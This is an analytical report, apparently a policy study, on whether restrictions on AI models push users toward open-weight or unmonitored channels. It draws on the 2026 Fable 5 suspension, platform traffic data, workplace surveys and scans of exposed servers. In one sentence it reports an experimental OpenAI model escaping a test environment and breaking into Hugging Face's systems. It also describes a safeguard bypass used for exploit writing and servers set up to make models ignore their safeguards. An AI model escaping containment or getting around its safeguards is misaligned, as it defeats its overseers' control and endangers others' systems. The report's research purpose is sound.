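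US cloud companies have offered DeepSeek's weights on their own servers. A business that switches from DeepSeek's API to one of these no longer sends its data to China, and its new host is one that US or European authorities can regulate. For the government that imposed the block, this moves use to a more governed channel. However, any bias or weak safeguard in the weights remains unless the host retrains the model or adds filters.

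Microsoft has distinguished between DeepSeek's service and its weights. It barred its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025, ClickOrlando reports. Yet by June 2026 it was considering a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 for Copilot Cowork, one of its business tools, as a cheaper alternative to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* (Liang, 2026). Its customers would be using a Chinese model under an American company's contracts and controls. Microsoft was considering this to cut costs, so it isn't evidence that a block moved anyone, but it does show that a more governed substitute can be commercially attractive.

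That substitute exists only because the weights are open. If DeepSeek had kept them private, companies would have had to use its service or go without the model. China's draft export control could put foreign users of some future models in a similar position. If their own governments blocked the developer's API, they could not use an American host unless the Chinese authorities had licensed the transfer.

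## The 2026 US limits on closed models and the shift to Chinese ones

In June 2026, the US government abruptly cut off two leading closed models. Developers could turn to many good open-weight models, a lot of them Chinese, through routing platforms, an option Italians didn't have when they lost ChatGPT in 2023. News reports linked the order to rising interest in Chinese open models, but the usage data give that link only limited support.

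### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The public account of the order's terms comes from Anthropic because the government did not release the text,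 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit. If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable could not keep this ability from anyone. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, not everything Fable can do.

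On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

While Fable was offline, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit its unreleased GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, citing security concerns, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The limited preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the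 preview voluntary and said that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026).

Any displacement should be easier to find after the Fable order than after the GPT-5.6 preview, because Fable's users lost a tool they had already begun to use. The preview took no existing tool away, and people outside it could keep using GPT-5.5 for another 13 days.

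### How far the shift had gone before 12 June

An AFP report carried by Dawn says the restrictions increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. It says the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. However, most of that drop came before the order.

OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* analyses the platform's own request logs from 1 January to 14 June, so only the last two days fall after the order. In these logs, Chinese models had overtaken American ones by early June. DeepSeek's share fell from 9% at the start of the period to about 5% in February and March, recovered after the company released its V4 models on 24 April, and ended the period at 18%. OpenRouter says Chinese models seem to have gained share mainly from Google and OpenAI, whose models the order did not affect.

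Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a snapshot dated 14 April, puts the change even earlier. It shows that Chinese developers already had more than half of the tracked tokens. Codesota counts only the nine largest sources of traffic, which may explain why its date differs from OpenRouter's, but both dates precede the order.

*Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models of the previous week all came from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The US order came on the Friday evening of that week, too late to have caused this ranking.

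### Weekly traffic in June

*Quantitative Analysis*, an online article about the suspension, tracks each developer's traffic through June using OpenRouter's daily data. The totals and Anthropic's shares below come from the article, and the other columns follow from its figures by multiplication or addition. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

| Week in June | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Five Chinese developers |
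|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 33.0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 32.3% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 29.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 29.4% | 65.8% |

The three American companies already had a combined share of 33.0% in the week before the order, the same as AFP's figure for June. If both sources measure share the same way, the entire fall from 55% happened before Anthropic withdrew anything.

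Anthropic's traffic grew by almost a quarter between the first week and the fourth, but its share fell because total traffic grew by a third. The article emphasizes the decline from the second week, when Anthropic peaked at 5.95 trillion tokens. That week included the launch of Fable and the three days when people could use it, so starting there makes the decline look larger. The first week is a better guide to Anthropic's normal traffic.

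The combined share of the five Chinese developers did not rise after the order. It was 66.8% in the first week and 65.8% in the fourth. The article names Z.ai as the main winner because its share went from zero to 6.7% after it released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Over the same four weeks, DeepSeek's share fell from 28.9% to 22.1%, so much of GLM-5.2's traffic could have come from people already using another Chinese model. The share of developers not listed in the table rose from 0.2% to 4.8%, and some of these may also be Chinese. Even if all of them were, the Chinese share would have risen by less than four percentage points.

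GLM-5.2 came out in the same week that Fable's users were looking for a replacement, so its gains can't all be credited to the order. Traffic to GLM-5.1, an older Z.ai model that was available throughout, helps separate the effects of the two events. GLM-5.1 processed about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, then 42, 36 and 50 billion on the three days after it. On 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, traffic to the older model jumped to 231 billion. Two of the three days after the order were a weekend, but a rush of former Fable users should have been visible by Monday. The announcement explains the timing of the jump better than the order does, although some of the people it attracted may have been looking for an alternative to Fable.

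The size of Anthropic's loss also limits how much of GLM-5.2's traffic the order can explain. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have processed about 6.6 trillion tokens in the fourth week instead of 5.6 trillion. Even if all of the missing 1 trillion tokens had gone to GLM-5.2, they would account for less than half of the roughly 2.1 trillion it processed that week. Anthropic's loss was larger than this if Fable would have kept growing without the order.

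The article's figures are incomplete. Digital Today cites an OpenRouter total of 47.1 trillion tokens for the week to 15 June, up from 44.6 trillion the week before, whereas the article has 29 and 24 trillion. The article counts only the tokens that users send, not the models' answers. It also seems to leave out many smaller models, since eight developers account for 99.8% of its first week on a platform with hundreds of models. One missing model is GLM-5.1, which at 63 billion tokens a day should have given Z.ai about 1.8% of the first week's traffic, not zero. Including it reduces Z.ai's gain to about 5 percentage points and leaves the combined Chinese share roughly flat.

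### Price as an explanation

Chinese models were much cheaper than American ones before, during and after the suspension. Gordon compares DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million tokens of output, with Fable 5 at $50. OpenRouter gives a wider gap, between DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash at $0.18 and GPT-5.5 at $30.

Prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because some models use more tokens to finish the same task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the cost of running one standard set of tests on several models. GLM-5.2 cost $712, Opus 4.8 cost $3,753 and Fable 5 cost $5,631. Fable 5 was about 8 times as expensive as GLM-5.2 for the full set of tests, but 11 times as expensive per output token. The saving was still large enough to attract a company that runs the same task thousands of times a day.

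Developers also increasingly used AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Agent traffic overtook human traffic on OpenRouter around 1 February. OpenRouter estimates that agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do, so a developer running agents has more to gain from a cheap model. V4 was the first DeepSeek model that OpenRouter judged good enough to run agents, and by the end of May, V4 Flash handled 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic.

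Buyers seem to have become more conscious of cost around this time. In a VentureBeat survey of users at US organisations with more than 100 employees, the share naming cost as a selection criterion rose from 25.4% in January to 36.7% in March. The survey had only 65 respondents, so chance could explain a rise of this size. Digital Today also links the growing gap between Chinese and American models to several US companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions.

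*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model at a tenth of the price would have roughly 12% to 16% more. This seems to contradict the price explanation, but the study compared different models, and the expensive ones were often better. Its result doesn't predict what developers will do when a cheap model becomes good enough for a task that used to need an expensive one, which is what OpenRouter describes after the release of V4.

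Later data also fit an explanation based on price. An OpenRouter ranking from after the release of GPT-5.6 puts GPT-5.6 Luna first, ahead of models from Tencent and DeepSeek. Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, at a fifth of the price of the flagship, Sol. It is American and closed, and the government had delayed its release only months before. Developers on the platform were evidently willing to use an American model once one was cheap enough.

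### Who uses routing platforms, and what they count

OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare prices and change models easily. They are the most likely to switch when a cheaper model appears or a familiar one becomes unavailable. Large companies are more likely to contract directly with a model developer or a cloud provider, and requests made under those contracts do not pass through OpenRouter. The platform's data therefore probably overstate how readily AI users in general change models.

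Its rankings also include free use. A free version of an Nvidia model is in the top ten of the ranking led by Luna. A developer who tries a free model for a week adds to its share without replacing a model they already use, and a promotion that coincides with a restriction can look like a lasting shift.

Token counts give the most weight to cheap, repetitive work. Suppose a company spends $1,000 on 20 million output tokens from Fable and $100 on about 29 million from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek then accounts for 59% of the company's output tokens but 9% of its spending. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that token volume on OpenRouter nearly tripled after March while the platform's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Total use of closed models can also rise while their share falls, and Taboga finds that it kept growing after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

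Vercel, which runs a competing gateway, publishes figures for both tokens and spending. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, the month of the order:

| Share of Vercel's gateway in June 2026 | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers | 29% | under 4% |
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 10.3% | 16.1% |

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 66% of the tokens on Vercel, twice their share on OpenRouter in the same month. The choice of platform can therefore change their measured share as much as half a year of competition did.

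Vercel's data show a rapid shift in token volume toward open-weight developers, which had only 11% of tokens in April. Most of the growth came from DeepSeek, but much of it may have preceded the order, and monthly totals can't separate the first twelve days of June from the rest. Spending shifted less. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about its April level, while OpenAI's rose by 2.8 points, so some of Anthropic's loss probably went to OpenAI, another American developer.

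GLM-5.2 again grew quickly on Vercel, where its daily volume rose about 50-fold between 16 June and the end of the month. But the number of customers using it grew much faster than the number of tokens they sent. This would be expected if many companies were testing the model and few had moved their main work to it. A Chinese analyst quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* describes the result as "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

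Vercel's token shares are useful for assessing the displacement claim because they are grouped by the company that served the model. They count DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which serve their own models on the gateway, so growth in this group suggests that users are switching to foreign APIs, not just that they are interested in Chinese weights. OpenRouter's shares are grouped by the model's developer, so its figures for DeepSeek V4 may include requests that ran on another company's servers. Neither platform records the use of models that people download and run privately, so their data can't show whether the order increased unmonitored use.

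### What Fable's users did instead

The only study of the suspension with a control group suggests that most of Fable's users stayed with Anthropic. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers on GitHub who used Fable in the three days before the order. The evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to them naming the model used.

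| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Before the order | 82.3% |
| During the suspension | 0.9% |
| After Fable's return (2–15 July) | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the pull requests named Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available. The displacement rate may have been high for these developers, but most of the recorded use moved to another model from the same provider, which could still filter requests and close accounts.

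These percentages include only pull requests with a line crediting Claude. A developer who moved entirely to GLM-5.2 would no longer be counted, so the study can't measure how many people left Anthropic. The low figure after Fable's return doesn't show that users had left, either. Anthropic initially let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and from 8 July they had to pay for it with usage credits. Some users may have found Opus 4.8 adequate, and others may have saved Fable for difficult work.

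Hua compared the 297 developers who had used Fable with a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, to see whether losing Fable made their pull requests less likely to be accepted within seven days. Access to Fable raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Fable's users opened 4.8 pull requests per day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, including any written with other companies' models.

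If losing Fable did little harm to these developers' work, they had little reason to look for a foreign replacement. But acceptance is a weak measure of quality here, because more than 90% of pull requests were already succeeding and 95% of the sampled ones were accepted by their own authors. The result also concerns ordinary programming, and someone who wanted Fable for a harder task, including finding ways to attack software, might have missed it more.

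OpenRouter could measure switching more directly because it can group requests by API key. It could compare keys that sent requests to Fable between 9 and 12 June with similar keys that used only Opus 4.8. If, for example, the Chinese share of traffic rose from 30% to 40% among the Fable keys and from 30% to 37% among the others, the order would account for about 3 of the 10 points. The remaining 7 would reflect cheaper models, GLM-5.2 and other changes that affected everyone. The comparison would miss users who left OpenRouter to run a model on their own machines.

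### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face moved from closed models to an open-weight one for defence rather than attack. An experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to preliminary accounts that JP Schnapper-Casteras summarises in an Atlantic Council article. When Hugging Face tried to examine the evidence with AI, hosted models blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems.

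The restriction in this case was a provider's safety filter, not a government order. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct how an intruder got in, and their requests can look like an attacker's. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its account of Fable. It deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a wider margin for Fable than for any earlier launch. The filter it added before Fable's return catches even more harmless work. Measures that make a closed model harder to misuse can therefore give defenders a reason to keep an open one available.

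Under the net-harm condition, the move to a private machine probably reduced harm. No provider could monitor the use, but its purpose was to understand an attack. A count of unmonitored use would still include it alongside a criminal's switch to the same model. The case is weak evidence of how often either kind of switch happens, because the company had unusual expertise in running open models. The account also doesn't establish how much the model helped or whether another provider would have allowed the work.

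Attackers can take the same route after a refusal, and a provider that turns them away won't learn what they do next. The benefit to defenders also depends on how good their alternatives are. If a hosted service can verify an investigator and relax its filters, the investigator may not need an open model, and the provider can still watch for abuse.

### Open weights as the destination

The Fable order and the refusals at Hugging Face restricted closed models. A limit on open weights might instead move people from open models to closed ones, for example from GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 costs roughly five times as much for the same set of tests, so many developers would probably look first for another cheap model or do less.

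Some policymakers have considered barring US companies from offering Chinese models. Under such a ban, an American developer might lose the hosted version but still be able to download the weights. The June data can't be used to estimate a displacement rate for this ban, or for a Chinese decision to stop publishing weights, because anyone could still use both the weights and the hosted versions throughout the suspension.

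## Surveys, network scans and misuse reports on unmonitored use

Researchers have studied AI use that OpenRouter and Vercel can't record by surveying workplaces, scanning the internet for self-hosted models, and examining applications and criminal forums. They have found plenty of unapproved and unmonitored use, but have seldom recorded whether a restriction caused it.

### Suspicion of prohibited use at work

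Between March and May 2025, the research company Gartner (2025) carried out the survey of cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites. Its 69% figure combines organisations that had evidence of staff using prohibited public AI tools with those that only suspected it, and Gartner's announcement gives no separate figures for the two groups.

Gartner's figure also counts organisations, not employees. If each of a firm's 120 employees has an independent 1% chance of using a prohibited chatbot, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. The figure could therefore be the same whether 99% of staff obey the bans or most ignore them.

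Even an exact count of rule-breakers wouldn't give a displacement rate without a comparison group. Suppose 30% of staff use chatbots at firms that allow them. If 6% use them at similar firms with a ban, about a fifth of the use has continued despite the ban, and if 24% do, about four fifths has. Gartner's announcement includes no figure for firms that allow the tools.

The survey is also about *public* AI tools, whose developers can mostly still see how they are used, so it is weak evidence of a move to open-weight models. Gomes also cites Gartner's prediction that more than 40% of enterprises will have security or compliance incidents linked to shadow AI by 2030, but a forecast isn't evidence of what restrictions have done.

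### What employees admit

Surveys of employees come closer to measuring use. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* reports another Gartner survey, in which over 57% of employees used personal AI accounts for work and 33% admitted entering sensitive work information into public or unapproved tools. A further figure, the 36% who download or use unapproved tools on work devices, comes closest to measuring private use of open-weight models, but it includes both people who install a program and people who only visit a website.

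*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools their employers provided (42%), and some used both. In the same survey, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. That could include pasting a confidential document into an approved tool, so the 44% isn't the share who used a banned tool.

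In the same survey, 61% avoided revealing when they had used AI. People who hide their use from a manager may also hide it from a researcher, which would make the other figures too low. But a ban is only one reason for secrecy. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Some may have worried about how it would make them look.

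Comparing firms with and without bans can also mislead, because unapproved use sometimes causes the ban. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If other firms did the same, firms with bans would tend to be those whose staff were already keen users, and high unapproved use there would be little evidence of the ban's effect.

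The cost of shadow AI is similarly hard to isolate. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, but they may also have had weaker security in general. The harm is also mainly to the employer's own data, whereas the case for restricting open weights rests more on harm to other people.

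### Comparing workplaces

Danish evidence suggests that employers' restrictions prevent some use rather than just hiding it. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Workers saw substantial potential in ChatGPT, but employer restrictions and a perceived need for training often held them back. Workers who had switched to a personal account would have had less reason to report being held back.

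Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They found that employer encouragement, in-house models and training raised adoption, and that take-up was almost twice as high where employers actively promoted AI. Even without any of these measures, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work, though only about 7% did so daily.

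The difference isn't an estimate of what a ban would do, because an employer that doesn't encourage chatbots has not necessarily banned them, and employers that invest in AI may attract staff who like it. But it makes both extreme assumptions less plausible, because many people use chatbots without their employer's help and many others don't use them. The two Danish studies cover the same number of occupations and may share respondents, so they are not fully independent evidence.

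Workplace rules also vary in strictness. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) compares 103 ChatGPT users whose employers have policies on it with 121 whose employers do not. Its questionnaire lists policies such as limiting ChatGPT to certain departments, requiring training first, or allowing it only for documents below a given level of confidentiality. None of these is a complete ban. Since everyone in the sample uses ChatGPT, the study can't measure how many people gave it up because of a policy.

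*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes eight participants whose companies completely banned generative AI. Some of them disclosed using it secretly. One participant said it was hard to avoid because finding a chat message by keyboard during a meeting takes many steps while colleagues wait. These users had an unusually strong need, so they are probably more likely than most office workers to turn to secret use under a ban. Another participant said they would refuse to work for a company that didn't use generative AI. A survey of a firm's current staff would miss anyone who left for that reason.

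The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Netskope, which sells software that monitors companies' cloud traffic. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of workplace AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to at least 60% (TechCentral.ie, *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread*, 2026). If every user had at least one of the two kinds of account, the share with only a personal account fell from 75% to 40% or less.

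This fits Gomes's view that an approved alternative keeps more activity where somebody can audit it. But the percentages are shares of AI users, and the number of users may have changed. If it grew by two thirds, about as many people used personal accounts at the end of the year as at the start. Companies were also blocking tools. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports that nine in ten organisations now block at least one AI application. The fall could therefore be due to approved tools, blocks or both. Company software would also probably miss employees who switched to their own phones. Netskope could learn more by tracking individual firms and comparing those that introduced an approved tool in a given month with those that had not yet done so.

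### Scans for self-hosted models

Network scans can find open-weight models in use without surveying users. A researcher's computer contacts internet addresses and records which ones are running model servers. Most of this work concerns Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some common ways of installing it make it reachable from the whole internet without a password.

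*Silent Brothers* found about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, ran the project jointly with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched a commercial index of internet services for 15 programs, then sent test requests to a sample of the servers.

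| Study | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Machines running Ollama | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | Internet addresses running Ollama | 152,137 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Services using any of 15 programs | 320,102, of which 155,423 used Ollama |

The first two totals are much higher than the number of servers available at any one time. Xu and colleagues found 13,254 servers on an average day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. Some probably belonged to temporary cloud servers, and one machine can have several addresses over a year. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its machines only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for three quarters of its observations.

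The studies' counts also differ widely within the same week. Hou and colleagues counted 155,423 Ollama services on 20 April 2025, whereas Xu and colleagues' daily count peaked five days later at 16,821. Outdated entries in the index can't explain this ninefold gap by themselves, because about 80% of the Ollama services that Hou and colleagues sampled answered a request. Part of the gap may come from counting services instead of addresses, since many services can share one address. In one extreme case involving other programs, more than 6,000 services shared two addresses. Until someone reconciles the counts, the number of exposed servers is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

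Hou and colleagues' larger total also includes more than open-weight models. Programs that run or serve models make up 54% of it. Most of the rest are chat interfaces, which may pass requests to a closed model's API, and general programming tools that may not be running a model at all.

### Access control and the models in use

The share of servers without access control depends mostly on the program. Of the Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled, 80% answered at least one type of request without a password, and 57% responded to requests to generate text. For all but one of the other programs they tested, the share that answered was 16% or less. Weighting each program's rate by its number of services gives an overall rate of about 43%, and nearly all of the open services run Ollama.

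These rates apply only to servers visible from the internet. Xu and colleagues note that their scan misses machines behind firewalls, home routers or password-protected gateways. No scan can detect a model run on a laptop that is never connected to the internet. The visible servers belong disproportionately to people who were careless about security or wanted remote access, and people trying to avoid oversight have good reason to keep theirs hidden. The counts therefore can't be scaled up to estimate total private use.

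The models on the visible servers match the supply of quantized models in public repositories. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the formats it observed were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, present on 26% of machines. Meta's Llama family was the most common in both Ollama studies, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma.

Much of this activity is unlikely to replace use of a leading chatbot. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data accounts for 8% of model observations and has only 135 million parameters. A model of that size is useful for testing software or for very simple tasks. But nearly half of the machines SentinelLABS found offered models that could operate other software, so a stranger who reached one of these machines might be able to do more than generate text.

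SentinelLABS also found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with standing instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher because the researchers could read only some machines' instructions. The count may also miss models whose safeguards were removed from the weights, since they don't need such instructions.

Hosting companies could still intervene in some unmonitored use. In Xu and colleagues' data, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations. They could warn customers or disconnect their servers, as a third-party host could. Machines on home connections are harder to reach, and the studies differ on how common they are. SentinelLABS placed 56% of machines on telephone and broadband networks by one classification method and 32% by another. Xu and colleagues found a share of 22% among addresses whose registered names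 gave some indication of the owner.

Someone without a powerful computer could also send harmful requests to a stranger's exposed server, and neither the model's developer nor the inattentive owner would notice. In the displacement that Gomes describes, users instead run quantized copies themselves. Better default settings could reduce outsiders' use of exposed servers without limiting who may download a model.

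The scans don't show why people host models. A server responds the same way whether its owner was motivated by privacy, cost, curiosity or a ban on some other service. Timing can help narrow the explanations. The daily count of exposed servers in *Ollama in the Wild* rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over the year, peaking in April 2025 and falling by about a third by July. Anyone could download open weights throughout, so a restriction on them can't explain the rise. The scans ended four months before the US order on Fable and Mythos. A continued series, broken down by country, could show whether the number of exposed servers increased after that order or after a national block on a chatbot.

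### Applications built on safeguard-free models

Applications are clearer evidence of purpose than servers. 10a Labs classed 411 (25%) of the 1,643 GitHub applications in its study as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards.

The company classed the remaining 75% as "ambiguous", so no application counted as harmless. The largest groups by function were general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document-processing software (16%), and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. A cybersecurity tool may help an attacker or a company testing its own defences. Like the company's repository counts, these labels are a language model's unchecked judgements, so the 25% is only a rough estimate of the makers' intent.

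The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. Many of the applications may have no users besides their makers, so the number of applications isn't an estimate of how many people misuse the models.

Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs gives no comparable figure for AI applications in general, so safeguard-free models may not have become more popular relative to other models, despite this roughly five- or sixfold increase. 10a Labs links the increase to easier installation, and no new limit on open weights coincided with its start in mid-2025.

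Lin and colleagues found 229 GitHub applications and 52 commercial or public websites built on models without safeguards. Their GitHub count is lower than the other study's, but the difference isn't evidence of growth because the two studies used different searches and definitions. The websites are better evidence of demand, since one service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

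The operator of such a website can read customers' requests and close their accounts, so the channel is not strictly unmonitored. But the operator earns money by not refusing requests. The same applies to some of the 110 GitHub applications that connect a model to a messaging service and let people use it without technical skill. An authority acting against these services could look for an operator, a payment processor or a web host.

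### Where refused and banned users go

Evidence of displacement among malicious users would have to show that the same person lost access to one model and then used another. Most evidence of misuse covers only the second step.

The forum posts that Lin and colleagues examined come closest to showing that restrictions move criminals to less governed channels. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to models without safeguards, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members helped newcomers build their own alternatives to the commercial chatbots that other criminals sell. This is good evidence of a move towards open-weight models, but from paid criminal services, and Lin and colleagues identify low cost as the attraction. The listings do not show that a mainstream developer had first refused or banned these people.

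Two cases record both the restriction and how people responded to it. Hugging Face's investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model after hosted models blocked their work, and the software professionals under workplace bans used AI secretly. Both cases suggest that people with an urgent task will look for another tool. Determined criminals presumably would too, but that is an inference, since neither case involved an attacker trying to get around a restriction.

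SentinelLABS notes that AI developers have published reports of criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their platforms for spam, phishing, disinformation and intrusions. These reports complicate the displacement claim, because the groups chose monitored services when they could have downloaded an open-weight model. They may have wanted a more capable or easier-to-use model and expected to avoid detection.

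A developer sees only its own service, so its reports are much less informative about what happens after a ban. Suppose it closes 100 accounts for fraud and later recognises 20 of the users under new names. The other 80 may have returned undetected, switched to a foreign API, started running an open-weight model or given up. Anywhere from zero to 80% of the original group could have moved to open weights, and the developer's data can't narrow that range. If several developers shared data on banned accounts, they could trace moves between their services but not to private machines.

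Child-protection organisations see illegal images after somebody has made or shared them. They can't always tell from an image which model produced it, let alone whether its maker had tried another service first. Lin and colleagues found applications whose role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, which shows that people use open-weight models for this purpose but not what they used before.

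Police investigations could help distinguish people who moved to open-weight models after a refusal from those who had used them from the start. A suspect's computer may hold both a downloaded model and a record of earlier refusals or a closed account, with dates for each. Even a few dozen such cases would help, although people whom the police catch may be less careful than those they don't.

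## Tests of the models and services users move to

Researchers can seldom tell from usage records where people went after losing a model, but they can test likely replacements. They send the same requests to the original model and a replacement, then compare the answers. These tests help estimate the expected harm per use in the new channel (h1 in the net-harm condition) and the capability that users lose by moving.

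### What resellers deliver

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on shadow APIs. The researchers started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, and found 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, which led them to more papers and more resellers. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted.

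Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was written, leaving their customers without access. The search could find only resellers that appear in public research code, so its results can't be generalized to the resellers criminals use.

Zhang and colleagues audited three popular resellers, which they label A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). They sent identical questions to the resellers and to the official APIs, and averaged three runs.

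| Reseller | Average accuracy loss, mathematics and science (points) | Average accuracy loss, medicine and law (points) | Endpoints matched to the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 17.0 | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.6 | 15.7 | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.5 | 14.8 | 4 of 8 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models tested in medicine and law, accounts for almost all of the losses in those fields. It answered 83.82% of medical licensing questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each reseller. It lost 40 to 43 points on legal questions. The other two models did much better, although reseller A's version of DeepSeek's chat model lost 10 points in law.

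The three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the official version on medical questions between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. Three separate resellers would be unlikely to get such similar results by chance, so they may share a supplier or mishandle the same setting. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the resellers save money by cutting the model's "thinking budget", the amount of reasoning it does before answering. A fault in shared software could also explain the results, since 11 of the 17 services run on open-source systems, most of them from one family.

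### What a fingerprint can prove

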